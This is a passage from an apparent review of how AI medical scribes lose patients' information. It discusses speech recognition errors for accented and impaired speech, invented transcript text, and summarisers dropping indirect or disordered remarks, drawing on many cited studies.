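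McGuire had five systems transcribe 2,400 short sentences read by 24 non-native speakers of English. He used match error rate, which resembles WER but adds inserted words to the denominator, so it cannot exceed 100%. The average error rate for the non-native speakers was between 5.4% and 8.6%, depending on the system. It was between 12% and 17% for the four Vietnamese speakers and between 2% and 4% for the four Hindi speakers. For four American speakers reading the same sentences, it was below 1% on every system.

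These rates are low by the standards of a few years ago, but the non-native speakers' average was roughly eight to twelve times the Americans'. The test was also easy, because McGuire kept only sentences made of common words, which rules out most of what a patient might say about medicines or diagnoses. When the learners told a story in their own words, error rates were 6.3–9.6% with disfluencies kept and 10.3–14.2% without. Differences between language backgrounds were no longer statistically significant, but each background had only three or four speakers.

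Language models may be able to correct some speech recognition errors. *Accents Still Confuse AI* reports that Whisper made significantly more errors when non-native speakers read clinical texts, and that passing the transcripts through the language model GPT-4o recovered the lost accuracy. This is encouraging for AI scribes, which already send the transcript to a language model. The model can turn "high per tension" back into "hypertension", but it can only guess at a word that is missing altogether, and a good guess for a typical patient may be wrong for the one who was speaking.

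Averages for an accent can also hide large differences between people. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, took five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, some of Punjabi heritage. They used the verbatim version of Whisper that Wagner and colleagues built. The average WER was 9.9%, but individual WERs ranged from 3% to 32%. WERs were lower for the men of Punjabi heritage than for the others, contrary to what earlier research on minorities might suggest.

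The man with the highest WER, whom the researchers call Matthew, spoke fast, articulated loosely and often broke off or repeated words. Another man spoke almost as fast but articulated clearly, and had the lowest WER. The number of disfluencies was a poor predictor of errors because the kind mattered more. The software transcribed 93% of fillers correctly but only 30–56% of broken-off and repeated words. Regional accent did seem to explain the errors for one Bradford man, who often barely pronounced "the".

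Thirteen speakers are too few to rank accents. The true error rates may also be a little higher than these, because the researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting the software's own output and could have overlooked mistakes that sounded plausible. Still, given the range of error rates, a trial in which a product worked for a few people is not enough to show that it "works with Yorkshire accents".

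Speech recognition is still poor for some dialects. Mansoor and colleagues tested 20 short clips of Emirati Arabic and found WERs of 48.8–61.8% with default settings. Six of 20 Saudi clips and 14 of the 20 Emirati clips had a WER above 30% on all eleven systems, so switching supplier would not have helped. Most systems stayed below 10% on European languages and Mandarin. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of the "errors" may be correct words spelled differently. Even so, the gap has closed much less for these speakers than for people who speak English with a mild foreign accent.

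### Aphasia, stuttering and slurred speech

Mei and colleagues compared recorded English interviews of 321 people with aphasia and 216 without. Across six commercial services, the word error rate (WER) was 12–17% for people with aphasia and 6–9% for the others. The gap remained when the researchers matched recordings on background noise, length and the speakers' age, gender, race and education. The paper dates from 2026, but the transcripts are from October 2023, so newer systems may do better. However, the researchers removed unintelligible words from the reference transcripts, so the error rates leave out the speech that was hardest to understand.

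Other figures for aphasia are much higher. *AphaVoice* (2026), which describes software that imitates aphasic speech, cites earlier research with WERs of 20–60% and an average of 38%. The figures may vary partly because of differences in how severe the speakers' aphasia was, which ASR system was used and how the transcripts were cleaned, so no single WER applies to all aphasic speech.

*AphaVoice* also reports deletions separately. In transcripts of its synthetic speech, deletions made up 43–49% of the errors, substitutions 31–35% and insertions about 20%. The deletions are less alarming than they look, because the researchers attribute them to fillers and to agrammatism, a symptom of aphasia in which speakers leave out grammatical words such as "the" and "is". These results can't show how often software loses a meaningful word from a real patient.

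Stuttering can break a word into pieces, stretch it or block it for several seconds. Gulzar, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Token-Level Modeling of Dysfluency and Fluency Shaping Artifacts*, tested a fast version of Whisper and found a word error rate of 31.1% on recordings from German stuttering therapy and 28.9% on English audiobooks with artificial stutters. They report only the total error rate, not how many words were left out. Their German transcripts include false starts, so some of the German errors may be false starts that Whisper removed.

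Additional training on the therapy recordings cut the German word error rate (WER) to 21.4% at best, or about one error for every five words. When the researchers trained the model to transcribe and identify therapy techniques at the same time, the WER rose to 74.3%. German may have made the task harder, because Whisper's vocabulary of word fragments splits German words into more pieces than English ones.

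Repetition seems to do more harm than pauses or fillers, at least in synthetic speech. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *VOCALBENCH-DF*, altered 2,300 spoken questions and had GPT-4o answer them from Whisper's transcripts. The system kept 83% of its usual accuracy when sounds and words were repeated, 94% when pauses were added and 96% when fillers were added. Human listeners rated almost all of the altered questions as understandable, so a person in the room could still have understood most of what the software lost.

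Dysarthria, in which weak or poorly controlled muscles slur the speech, also lowers ASR accuracy, according to earlier research that Cohn and colleagues cite. In the Bradford and Leicester recordings, Wormald and Harrington found mainly substitutions and deletions for the two men who articulated most loosely, because the sound contained less evidence of which word the speaker meant. Neither man had a speech disorder, but dysarthria may cause errors in the same way. Someone with severe dysarthria may know exactly what they want to say but produce speech that contains even less of this evidence.

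### Invented text and the losses it hides

ASR can also write words that nobody said. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia through Whisper twice in spring 2023. They looked for transcripts that changed between runs and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked the results by hand. Transcripts of 187 recordings (1.4%) contained an invented phrase or sentence. The true number may be higher, since this method would miss an invention that was the same in both runs.

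Thirty-eight percent of Whisper's fabrications were potentially damaging, including made-up illnesses, relationships and violence. When one man recalled telling his wife that there was nothing wrong with him, Whisper added a remark about someone having "quite a handicap".

Invented text was more common when silence took up more of the recording, which put people with aphasia at greater risk. Their recordings averaged 15.5 seconds and 12 words, compared with 7.8 seconds and 16 words for the other speakers. Whisper transcribes by predicting the next piece of text from the sound and from what it has already written. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) explains that the same part of the model also estimates whether anyone is speaking. When the sound gives little evidence of what was said, Whisper may continue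 with fluent text, such as the "Thank you for watching!" that ends many online videos.

Invented text can hide an omission. One speaker in the aphasia collection said, "pick the bread and peanut butter." Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter" and continued with a made-up line from a recipe. The recipe line is the more obvious error, but Whisper also dropped the word "peanut", which would be the more dangerous error in an allergy history. A complete, grammatical sentence gives someone less reason to replay the recording than a blank space or a broken sentence might.

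Error counts can also hide missing speech. To calculate word error rate, a program aligns the transcript with the reference using the fewest possible changes. If Whisper replaced Margaret's nine words about the towels with nine unrelated ones, the program would count nine substitutions and no deletions, even though her whole sentence was missing. A low deletion rate is therefore reassuring only if the researchers also looked for invented text.

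The 1.4% rate applies to recordings about one sentence long. If a visit contained 100 such stretches of speech, each with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one invention would be about three in four. The risk for a real visit could be very different, since inventions probably cluster around particular speakers and silences. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found inventions in 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one of them, Whisper inserted a line about "my wife, whom I loved so much" into a woman's description of her mother's death.

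The problem persisted in Whisper large-v3, a later version than the 2023 software. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala gave it everyday sounds that contained no speech, it wrote text for 44% of them. Retraining can help. Wagner and colleagues added recordings of pure noise to their training data, with blank transcripts as the correct answers. Their model produced no harmful inventions on the recordings that had caused inventions in the aphasia study, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten.

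Suppressing invented text can cause real speech to be lost again. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala altered Whisper's internal calculations to make it more likely to classify audio as containing no speech. The strongest version cut the share of the everyday sounds for which Whisper invented text from 44% to 1.5%, but it also rejected 9.7% of recordings of real speech. A milder version invented text for 8.4% of the sounds and rejected 1.9% of the speech recordings. The rejected speech came from audiobooks, whose readers speak clearly and rarely pause for several seconds mid-thought, so quiet or hesitant speakers might well lose more.

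## From transcript errors to missing facts: tests of whole systems

When transcription software gets a word wrong, the summariser may correct the error using the rest of the conversation, copy the error into the summary, or leave out the affected passage. Researchers can only tell which happens by following a conversation from speech to finished summary. Few studies do this, and most of them use actors.

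### What happens to a garbled sentence

Suppose Margaret tells the nurse that the new tablets make her dizzy, and the ASR writes "busy". If the nurse replies, "How long have you been feeling dizzy?", the transcript will contain the right word, and the summary will probably mention dizziness. If nobody repeats the word, the summariser may copy the error and report that Margaret has been busy since starting the tablets, or it may take the sentence for small talk and drop it. If it copies the error, the nurse at least has an odd line to query.

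Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, measured how often repetition prevents a fact from being lost. SOAP notes set out the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan. The researchers had eight language models write these notes from transcripts, split each note into separate facts and compared them with the facts in a clinician's note of the same consultation. Omission rates varied much more between models, from 8.5% to 24.0%, than contradiction rates, which ranged from 6.2% to 7.9%.

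The clinicians' notes, like other reference notes, were incomplete. The models included many details that the clinicians had not, and the transcripts supported 92% of these additions.

Latif and colleagues then planted errors in the transcripts. The models recovered from 38.6% of them, often because the same information appeared elsewhere in the conversation. When it did not, substituted words were especially likely to reach the note. Examples include a lost "not" and a medical term replaced by one that sounds the same, such as "ilium" (a hip bone) for "ileum" (part of the gut). An unrecovered error may end up in the note or cause the fact to be omitted, and the 38.6% figure does not separate the two.

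Repetition may protect atypical speakers less than other people. Suppose the software garbles a given statement 10% of the time for one patient and 30% of the time for another. If each patient says it twice and the errors are independent, the software will garble both versions 1% of the time for the first patient and 9% for the second. Both patients lose less, but the second is now nine times as likely as the first to lose the fact, up from three times. In practice the errors will not be independent, because if slurred speech makes "wheeze" unrecognisable once, it will probably do so again. Repetition by somebody else, such as a nurse who says the patient's answer back to her, should help more, but nobody repeated Margaret's single mention of the bathroom floor.

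### Why counting wrong words is not enough

WER can be a poor guide to whether a clinician will misunderstand the patient. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) collected 298 patient remarks that commercial ASR had transcribed imperfectly. Some came from 21 real telephone calls in which an automated agent checked on people after cataract surgery, and the rest from 21 mock GP consultations. Two clinicians compared each transcript with what the patient had said and judged whether the errors would change their understanding of the patient's condition.

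Most of the errors were harmless. WER and the other standard measures scored the errors with a significant clinical impact only slightly worse than the harmless ones. In the researchers' example, "there is some extra bleeding" becomes "there isn't some extra bleeding", which reverses the meaning with one wrong word in five.

The study probably makes WER look like a somewhat worse measure than it is. The researchers left out perfectly transcribed remarks and deliberately added some with many errors, so the average WER in the sample was 51%. Correlations tend to be weaker when the easy cases are missing, and WER may be a better guide for comparing whole conversations or products. The clinicians also saw only the few turns before each remark, so they could not use anything the patient said later. They disagreed on 21% of the remarks before discussing them, mostly over whether an error had a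 minimal effect or none.

Ellis and colleagues tested only transcripts, while Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues also tested summaries in *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025). The second team recorded 20 simulated consultations in African-accented English. The people playing doctors did not know what was on the patients' cue cards, so they had to ask real questions. Nine language models summarised each consultation twice, once from a human transcript and once from a Whisper transcript with a WER of 23.8%. Another language model scored the summaries on whether they included the important symptoms, diagnoses and treatment, contained nothing invented and were clear.

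The paper says that summaries made from Whisper's transcripts scored 2 to 5 points lower on average, on a 100-point scale. Its figures for the nine models give an average drop of 2.1 points. GPT-4o lost 2.0 points, Claude 3 Sonnet 4.1 and one small open model 7.1, while two other small models scored slightly higher with the worse transcripts. Those two increases suggest that some of the differences are noise.

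A drop of about 2 points is small for such a poor transcript, which suggests that the models compensated for many of the errors. But the score combines omissions with invention and style, so a summary that omitted an allergy could recover some points by being well organised. The drop also does not measure a gap between accents, because Sanni and colleagues did not summarise a matching set of consultations with other accents, and Whisper's errors would have lowered scores for those speakers too. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier.

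### The closest direct test

The best way to find out whether AI summaries leave out more of what some speakers say is to measure the omission gap, which is one group's omission rate minus another's when both have conveyed the same facts. Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring this gap in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, using a single AI scribe in a simulated GP surgery in Bristol.

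The researchers first tested the effect of communication style. Trained actors performed four scenarios (diarrhoea, sleep apnoea, work stress and headache) with five versions of the patient, each emphasising one personality trait. The researchers compared the 20 summaries with human-checked transcripts. Summaries for the extraverted patients had a median of 3.5 errors, mainly omissions, compared with 2.0 for the agreeable patients and 1.5 for the conscientious ones. None of the differences was statistically significant.

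To test the effect of accents, the researchers turned corrected transcripts of five consultations into scripts, which synthetic voices read aloud. In each version, either the patient or the doctor had an American, Chinese, Indian, Irish or Scottish accent, and the other speaker had a neutral synthetic voice. People with Irish, Chinese and Nigerian accents also recorded the patient's lines, bringing the total to 70 consultations. The number of errors did not differ significantly by the patient's accent (p = 0.851) or the doctor's (p = 0.98). Most errors were omissions, and the medians for hallucinations and factual mistakes were at or near zero. Summaries of consultations with Chinese- and Indian-accented doctors had the highest median number of omissions, 3.0.

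Every version of a consultation used the same words, so a difference between summaries could come only from the voices or from chance. This is a strength of the design, but it also limits the test to pronunciation. A patient speaking a second language may hesitate, choose an unexpected word or talk over the doctor, and a script read turn by turn in an intelligible synthetic voice reproduces little of that.

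The transcripts did contain accent errors. The scribe confused short words such as "a" and "the", put word boundaries in the wrong place and replaced rare words and names. It also sometimes missed negative endings, for example turning "can't" into "can". Most of these mistakes would be harmless in a summary, but a missed negative reverses a fact, and the error may be corrected only if the fact is repeated elsewhere.

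Speech impairments had a much larger effect, though this was measured only in transcripts. Draper and colleagues used public recordings of people with five kinds of impairment. The scribe recognised speech affected by cleft palate or vowel disorders almost perfectly. It did badly with articulation disorders and significantly worse than perfect with phonological impairment, in which a speaker regularly replaces or leaves out certain sounds, as in "tat" for "cat". The scribe never summarised these recordings because the speakers were not talking about their health, so it remains unknown how many facts their medical notes would lose.

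### What so small a test could miss

A p-value of 0.851 means that if accent made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least as large as the observed ones about 85% of the time. It does not mean there is an 85% chance that accents are equal. A small sample can easily give the same result when there is a real difference, so a result that is "not significant" does not show that there is no difference.

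The 70 consultations work out at only five for each accented voice in each role. Suppose a summary for a patient with the neutral voice omits two facts on average, or about ten in five summaries, and that omissions vary no more than purely random events would. If an accent raised the true average to three, a comparison with the neutral voice would have only about a one in six chance of being statistically significant. The chance would be about two in five if the accent doubled the average, and about 85% if it tripled it. These estimates are generous, because some consultations are harder to summarise than others and the extra variation makes differences harder to detect.

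Pooling the accents would not help much, because there would be 40 summaries for accented patients but still only five for the neutral voice. Even then, omissions would have to be about two and a half times the neutral level for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The choice of statistical test could also matter. The natural way to compare two accents is to match their summaries by scenario, headache with headache and rash with rash. With five pairs, an exact rank test cannot produce a p-value below 0.0625, even if the accented patient does worse in every scenario. If the individual accents were compared this way, none of the comparisons could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. With four scenarios per communication style, the lowest possible p-value is 0.125. An unmatched rank test could reach significance with four summaries in each group, but only if every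 summary in one group had more errors than every summary in the other. The difference between extraverted and conscientious patients was not significant, even though the extraverted patients' median was more than twice as high.

A confidence interval shows the problem more clearly than a p-value. If five summaries for one accent contained a total of ten omissions and five for another accent also contained ten, the best estimate would be no difference, but the 95% interval would run from less than half as many omissions to about two and a half times as many. To claim that two groups are equal for practical purposes, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a gap would be tolerable, then collect enough summaries to show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

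The Bristol study is fairly good evidence that an intelligible accent did not triple this scribe's omissions, but weak evidence about smaller increases. A 50% increase would matter a great deal to patients, and the study would probably have missed it. The study sensibly recommends that hospitals test scribes with their own mix of accents and impairments, but a hospital that tries only five consultations per accent will have the same difficulty detecting an increase of that size.

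### Noise, masks and dialect

A larger group of scribes took part in a test by the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to former members of the US armed forces. Ashok Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave recordings of five acted consultations to 11 scribes and, for each case, three human note-takers. Federal Practitioner explains that six people then rated every note on ten qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness, for a maximum of 50 points. Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026) gives the average scores:

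| Consultation | Difficulty | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | None added | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy visit | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Patient and clinician with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

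Noise did by far the most damage. On average, the AI scribes missed facts that a person could still hear, since the human notes for the noisy case scored higher than those for any other. Anyone who talks quietly in a busy ward or a shared lounge may be at a similar disadvantage, though nobody in the test had an unusually weak voice.

The two accented cases are poor evidence of an accent gap. Their AI notes scored higher than those for the other three cases, and the difference between AI and human notes was smallest for these two and not significant. This doesn't show that accents are harmless, because each difficulty appeared in one or two consultations about different illnesses, so the effect of an accent can't be separated from the effect of the case. A fair comparison would need the same pharmacy visit with and without the accent.

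The scores also measure overall quality, not omissions. The closest measure of omissions is thoroughness. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human-Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports that this was where AI notes fell furthest behind human notes across the five cases, by 1.23 points on a five-point scale. The human note-takers were not working under the time pressure of a clinic, so the comparison probably overstates the quality of the notes they would normally write.

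A Dutch test did use the same underlying consultation for several kinds of patient. Hoekman, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters*, wrote five versions of an ear, nose and throat consultation and five of a cancer surgery consultation. One version of each was straightforward. In the others, a companion joined in, a nurse interrupted and cut the visit short, the patient kept digressing, or the patient spoke Gronings, a dialect of the northern Netherlands. Clinicians scored three commercial systems' notes out of 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness.

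The dialect consultations had the lowest average score, 3.77, compared with 3.98 for the straightforward ones. The digressing patients, whom the researchers expected to be difficult, had the highest, 4.18. Digressing is unlikely to improve a medical note, so their 0.20 advantage over the straightforward patients makes it hard to put much weight on the dialect speakers' 0.21 disadvantage as a sign of a dialect gap. The researchers did not test for significance, used only two dialect scripts and found that the pattern varied between specialties and systems.

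Omission was nonetheless the systems' main weakness. Completeness averaged 3.81 and correctness 4.21, and the clinicians saw no hallucinations. Many of the omissions were partial. One note listed "Follow-up" but left out the six weeks the doctor had specified, and another left out the side in a test for vertigo. A third included chemotherapy in the plan but omitted that it depended on the scan and the operation. The systems date from December 2024, and their makers have probably changed them since.

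The consultations with a companion scored 4.09, so a relative's presence did no obvious harm. But unlike Ruth, these companions followed a script in a soundproof room, with only limited overlap between speakers.

### When there is more than one language in the room

Reports from real clinics are less reassuring and less precise than the scripted tests. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues observed 535 consultations with 12 Dutch GPs and trainees for *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026). About half of the consultations took place before the doctors began using a scribe. In interviews, GPs said that summaries tended to be worse when patients switched between languages or had several complaints, when several people were present, and when the consultation was by telephone. These were impressions, and the researchers did not measure omissions in any of these situations.

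They did count what went into the notes. With the scribe, the section for the patient's own account was 15% longer, but the note recorded 20% fewer symptoms and more about the plan. The patients and complaints differed between the two periods, so the scribe may not fully explain these changes, and a shorter list of symptoms could sometimes be better. Still, the result suggests that length is not a reliable measure of completeness.

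One of the GPs said that the summaries became less accurate when the conversation strayed from the main topic, which made the doctor less inclined to let it stray. A patient who would have mentioned a fall only after talking about the garden might then never mention it. No test of the summary would detect this loss, because the fall would not have come up in the conversation.

American clinicians have described similar problems in the AI drafts they correct. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, eight of those interviewed linked mistakes in medical terms to conditions such as accents or unclear audio. When relatives or interpreters were in the room, drafts sometimes included symptoms that someone other than the patient had described, or credited words to the wrong speaker. One draft included a spouse's transplant in the patient's history.

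Facts can also disappear when a conversation goes through an interpreter. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five consultations between a Spanish-speaking patient or carer and an English-speaking clinician. They had the interpreter make 20 deliberate mistakes, then played the recordings to two AI scribes. The recordings included the original Spanish as well as the interpreter's English, so the scribes had a chance to recover what the interpreter left out.

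The two scribes mostly failed to recover what the interpreter left out. Of the interpreter's nine omissions, six affected one scribe's notes and seven affected the other's. When a carer said that a child coughed at night and wheezed, the interpreter mentioned only the cough. One scribe recorded the wheezing, presumably from the Spanish, but the other did not. The same thing happened with a yellow crust on a rash. In both cases, a doctor who spoke no Spanish would have learned more from the better scribe's note than from the conversation.

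Another patient said, in Spanish, "I do not hear that well" and described a ringing in one ear. The interpreter passed on only the ringing. One scribe wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", which turned the omission into a denial. The researchers counted this as an interpreter's error that had reached the note, but it could also count as a hallucination. If false denials like this are excluded, the number of omissions that carried over falls from six to four for one scribe and from seven to six for the other. With only nine omissions, each one changes the rate by 11 percentage points.

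The interpreter's mistakes reached the notes far more often when they were made in interpreting the patient or carer than in interpreting the clinician. Of ten mistakes in interpreting the patient or carer, eight reached the first scribe's notes and all ten reached the second's. Of ten in interpreting the clinician, three reached the first scribe's notes and two reached the second's. When the interpreter told a patient to take tablets every four hours, both scribes recorded the doctor's original instruction of every six hours.

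Rabotin and colleagues suggest that the scribes may handle English better than Spanish, or may give more weight to what clinicians say. The test cannot separate these explanations, because the clinicians always spoke English and the patients and carers spoke Spanish. Testing a consultation between a Spanish-speaking doctor and an English-speaking patient would help to separate them. The researchers also saw only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether the ASR had failed to transcribe the Spanish or the summariser had used the interpreter's version instead.

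These results show how patients who need interpreters could lose more information than other patients. The patient's words are in the recording, but the clinician who checks the note may have heard only the interpreter's version, which the note will match. The results do not show that these patients actually lose more, because there was no comparison with patients who did not need an interpreter.

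### Speakers missing from the tests

No published study appears to have run the speech of people with dementia or aphasia through an AI scribe and checked the summaries for missing facts. For both groups, the evidence of a disadvantage comes from transcripts. There also seem to be no such tests for people who stammer or have dysarthria, and studies of people with phonological impairment have tested only transcripts.

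An omission rate for these speakers cannot be calculated by combining the error rates in their transcripts with the share of planted errors that Latif and colleagues' models recovered from. WER counts words, many of which carry no fact, and the planted errors did not come from the voices of people with dementia. A summariser also has more chances to get a story right when the speaker tells it three times, and may have none when the speaker cannot find a word such as "stairs".

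The accent tests described here run from speech to summary, but they use actors, synthetic voices or scripts. None measures whether scribes omit more of what real patients say when the patients have an unfamiliar accent. One reason is that researchers have few recordings they can share. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13 collections of medical conversations from around the world. Only one clearly consisted of real clinical encounters, 162 of them in English, Hindi and Kannada, and it is not public.

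Indian consultations combine many of the difficulties that other researchers have tested one at a time. They often last around two minutes in a noisy room, with people mixing languages and relatives speaking for the patient. Scribes are already widely used there. The four organisations that Jaiswal and colleagues interviewed each evaluated their products with their own data and measures, so a hospital cannot compare the products' omissions or find out whose words each one omits.

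## Indirect, hedged and disordered speech that the summariser drops

Even if the ASR transcribed every word of Margaret's visit correctly and credited each one to the right speaker, the summariser could still leave out her fall. It has to discard most of the transcript to write a short note, and nothing made her remark about the bathroom floor look important.

### What makes a remark look important

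Developers build some of the selection into the product. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026) describes QUIXXS, a scribe that cuts the transcript into segments of about five minutes. GPT-4 reduces each segment to what seems medically relevant, and the software combines the results to fill in a template. A remark that sounds like small talk in minute 4 may therefore disappear before the model processes the sentence in minute 20 that explains it. In *From Generic to Personalized*, Kletter and Koeszegi (2026) instructed the model for an Austrian care home's scribe to write seven key points and exclude certain kinds of information.

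Within those limits, the model selects what to include. A remark is probably more likely to be included if the speaker states the fact directly, uses the vocabulary of clinical notes, and says something that fits a heading in the template. It also helps if the other person responds to the remark as something that matters, which is called uptake. "I fell in the bathroom on Tuesday", followed by "Did you hurt yourself?", has most or all of these advantages. Margaret's remark had none of them, and the nurse went on to ask about the tablets.

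The way these products work shows that instructions and templates affect what a summary includes. The effects of directness, vocabulary and whether the clinician follows up are an inference, based on the fact that language models reproduce patterns in the text they learned from and that clinical notes mostly record things patients said plainly and clinicians followed up. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that inserts the same fact into otherwise identical transcripts as a plain statement or a hint, with or without a follow-up question, and counts how often the summary records it.

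An excerpt from Gülegen and colleagues illustrates how uptake might affect a summary. A woman playing a patient says she has not been able to attend her seminars for months, and the doctor asks what she is studying. Later she mentions that she is often alone. The doctor asks whether she often feels lonely, and she agrees. The AI's account of her social life includes the loneliness but not the missed seminars, while the doctor's does the reverse. One example can't establish a pattern, but this difference is what one would expect if the model relied on uptake and the doctor on knowledge of how depression affects people.

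Templates can also reveal gaps. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in Dubai in which the scribe recorded that a psychiatrist had not assessed the patient's forensic history. Several of the psychiatrists welcomed such reminders. But a template can flag a missing topic only if it has a heading for that topic.

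### How much psychiatric summaries omit

Gülegen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that AI scribes lose content after transcription. Nurses, doctors and volunteers played patients in six admission interviews at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The transcripts were fairly good, with an average word error rate of 9.4%. The researchers compared the AI reports and the interviewers' own reports with the recordings, using a list of 209 possible items.

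The AI reports missed an average of 33.5 items per interview, compared with 6.3 for the human reports. The published scores imply that each interview established roughly 60 of the items, so the AI omitted about half of them and the interviewers omitted about a tenth.

The AI did best where answers tend to be short and factual. Reports were graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both omissions and unsupported additions. The AI reports scored 1.00 for family history and 0.90 for medical history, but only 0.64 for current complaints and 0.50 for psychopathology, the description of the patient's mental state. The human reports scored 1.00 for current complaints and 0.94 for psychopathology. Gülegen and colleagues attribute the AI's low score for complaints to the difficulty of capturing when symptoms began, how they developed and what the patient emphasised in a freely told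 story.

This result fits the idea that summarisers struggle with speech that isn't organised like a note, but doesn't prove it, because describing someone's mental state also depends on what the interviewer can see, and some of the errors began in the transcript. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The researchers' affiliations include the company that makes QUIXXS, but a commercial interest is unlikely to explain such a poor result.

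Newer models do well at a related task. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026), Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues gave ten models transcripts of three acted interviews and had them rate 100 symptoms as present, absent or not assessable. They also had 108 clinicians, mostly early in their careers, rate the interviews from video, though most saw only one. GPT-5.1 matched an expert panel's ratings 72% of the time, and the clinicians did so 68% of the time. Both scored lowest on the schizophrenia interview, at 60% and 58%.

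These results suggest that a recent model can find much of the evidence in a transcript when it has a list of symptoms to check. They don't show that it would mention the same symptoms in a summary, where it must also choose what to include.

### Hints and understatements

People who disclose a problem indirectly often mention a consequence and leave the listener to work out the cause. If Margaret says, "I don't bother with the stairs now," she may be breathless, afraid of another fall or sleeping downstairs. Because she names no symptom, a summariser may treat this as a remark about the house.

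A summariser is even more likely to omit something that the speaker minimises, because the speaker has said outright that it is unimportant. A woman might tell her social worker, "It's only a bit of a shove, when he's tired." A summariser that treats the shove as minor because she described it that way will omit it.

*Same violence, different answer* (2026), a test of how AI assistants respond to coercive control, describes a woman whose partner insists on seeing her location at all times. She asks an assistant to draft an apology for refusing. She doesn't call the demand abuse, and a summary that read only "wants help apologising to partner" would match her request but omit the surveillance.

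Implicature is meaning that a speaker suggests without stating. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested whether models could recover it from questions such as "Don't you feel cold?" A timid guest who asks this of a host sitting beside an open window probably means "Please close the window." Twelve models chose between five interpretations of each question. On 400 difficult items, they scored between 45% and 67%, while people scored 88%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the models, and GPT-5 scored 62%.

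The gap is probably smaller in ordinary conversation. Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, so the human score could hardly have fallen below 80%. They also chose some of the difficult items because models and people had disagreed about them. GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set of items, although having written the scenarios gave it an advantage. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that larger models came closer to human interpretations of indirect requests and expressions of feeling.

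These tests are also easier than writing a summary because Arai and Ren's models were told which sentence to interpret, and their input included the right answer. A summariser has to notice, without being told, that one remark in half an hour of talk means more than its literal words.

*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how eight language models reply to messages that hint at suicidal thoughts. A language model wrote the 1,308 messages, and two people checked each one. GPT-4 judged between 36% and 86% of the replies suitable, depending on the model, with Gemini 1.5 scoring highest. The study had no human baseline.

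Li and colleagues interpret the low scores as a failure to recognise the hints, but their second test casts doubt on this. In that test, they told the models that the person had been expressing existential concerns. This should have helped if the models had simply missed the hints, but the share of suitable replies fell for six of the eight models, including from 61% to 34% for DeepSeek-R1. A suitable reply also had to encourage the person to seek support and avoid general reassurance, so a model could recognise the danger and still fail. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a summariser would record such a hint.

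Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, report more encouraging results. They built short case descriptions from the experiences of 180 people who had faced suicidality or self-harm, partner violence or substance misuse. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were highly accurate at detecting the type of risk, though suicidality was harder to detect than the other two. But the participants had supplied the details by answering structured questions about a known problem, which probably removed much of the indirectness before the models read the descriptions. Vowels and colleagues point out that people often disclose risk through vague or contextual language, and they cite earlier work in which a chatbot identified risk in only a minority of the cases that a human reader had marked.

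All these studies tested interpretations, replies or risk ratings. None measured how often a summary leaves out an indirect disclosure.

### Vague, repeated and contradictory accounts

Dementia can make speech hard to summarise even when every word is audible. People with Alzheimer's disease often speak fluently, but linguists have found that they tend to use more pronouns and vague nouns such as "thing", express fewer ideas for the number of words they use, and connect their sentences less clearly. They may also repeat themselves or lose track of what they were saying. These features vary between people and between types of dementia, and much of the research comes from tasks such as describing a picture rather than from nurses' visits.

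Margaret might say, "I had the thing on, and it went all down me, and it was hot." She could be describing a kettle, a shower or a pan of soup. A summariser has no basis for writing "scalded by kettle", and it may leave the incident out because it is unclear what happened. The nurse could find out by asking what the thing was. If she doesn't, a faithful summary can report only that something hot spilled on Margaret and that nobody established what it was.

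Summarisers also drop repetition. If Margaret asks, "Has the man been about the door?" four times in one visit, a summariser will sensibly mention the door once or not at all. But the repetition may be the important part, as a sign of failing memory or of fear about who might come in.

People also return to a subject long after the conversation has moved on. While the nurse is packing her bag, a patient might say, "It was the towels that kept me warm, you see," which explains the earlier remark about the bathroom floor. An AI scribe that summarises each five minutes separately may already have dropped that remark and be unable to connect the two.

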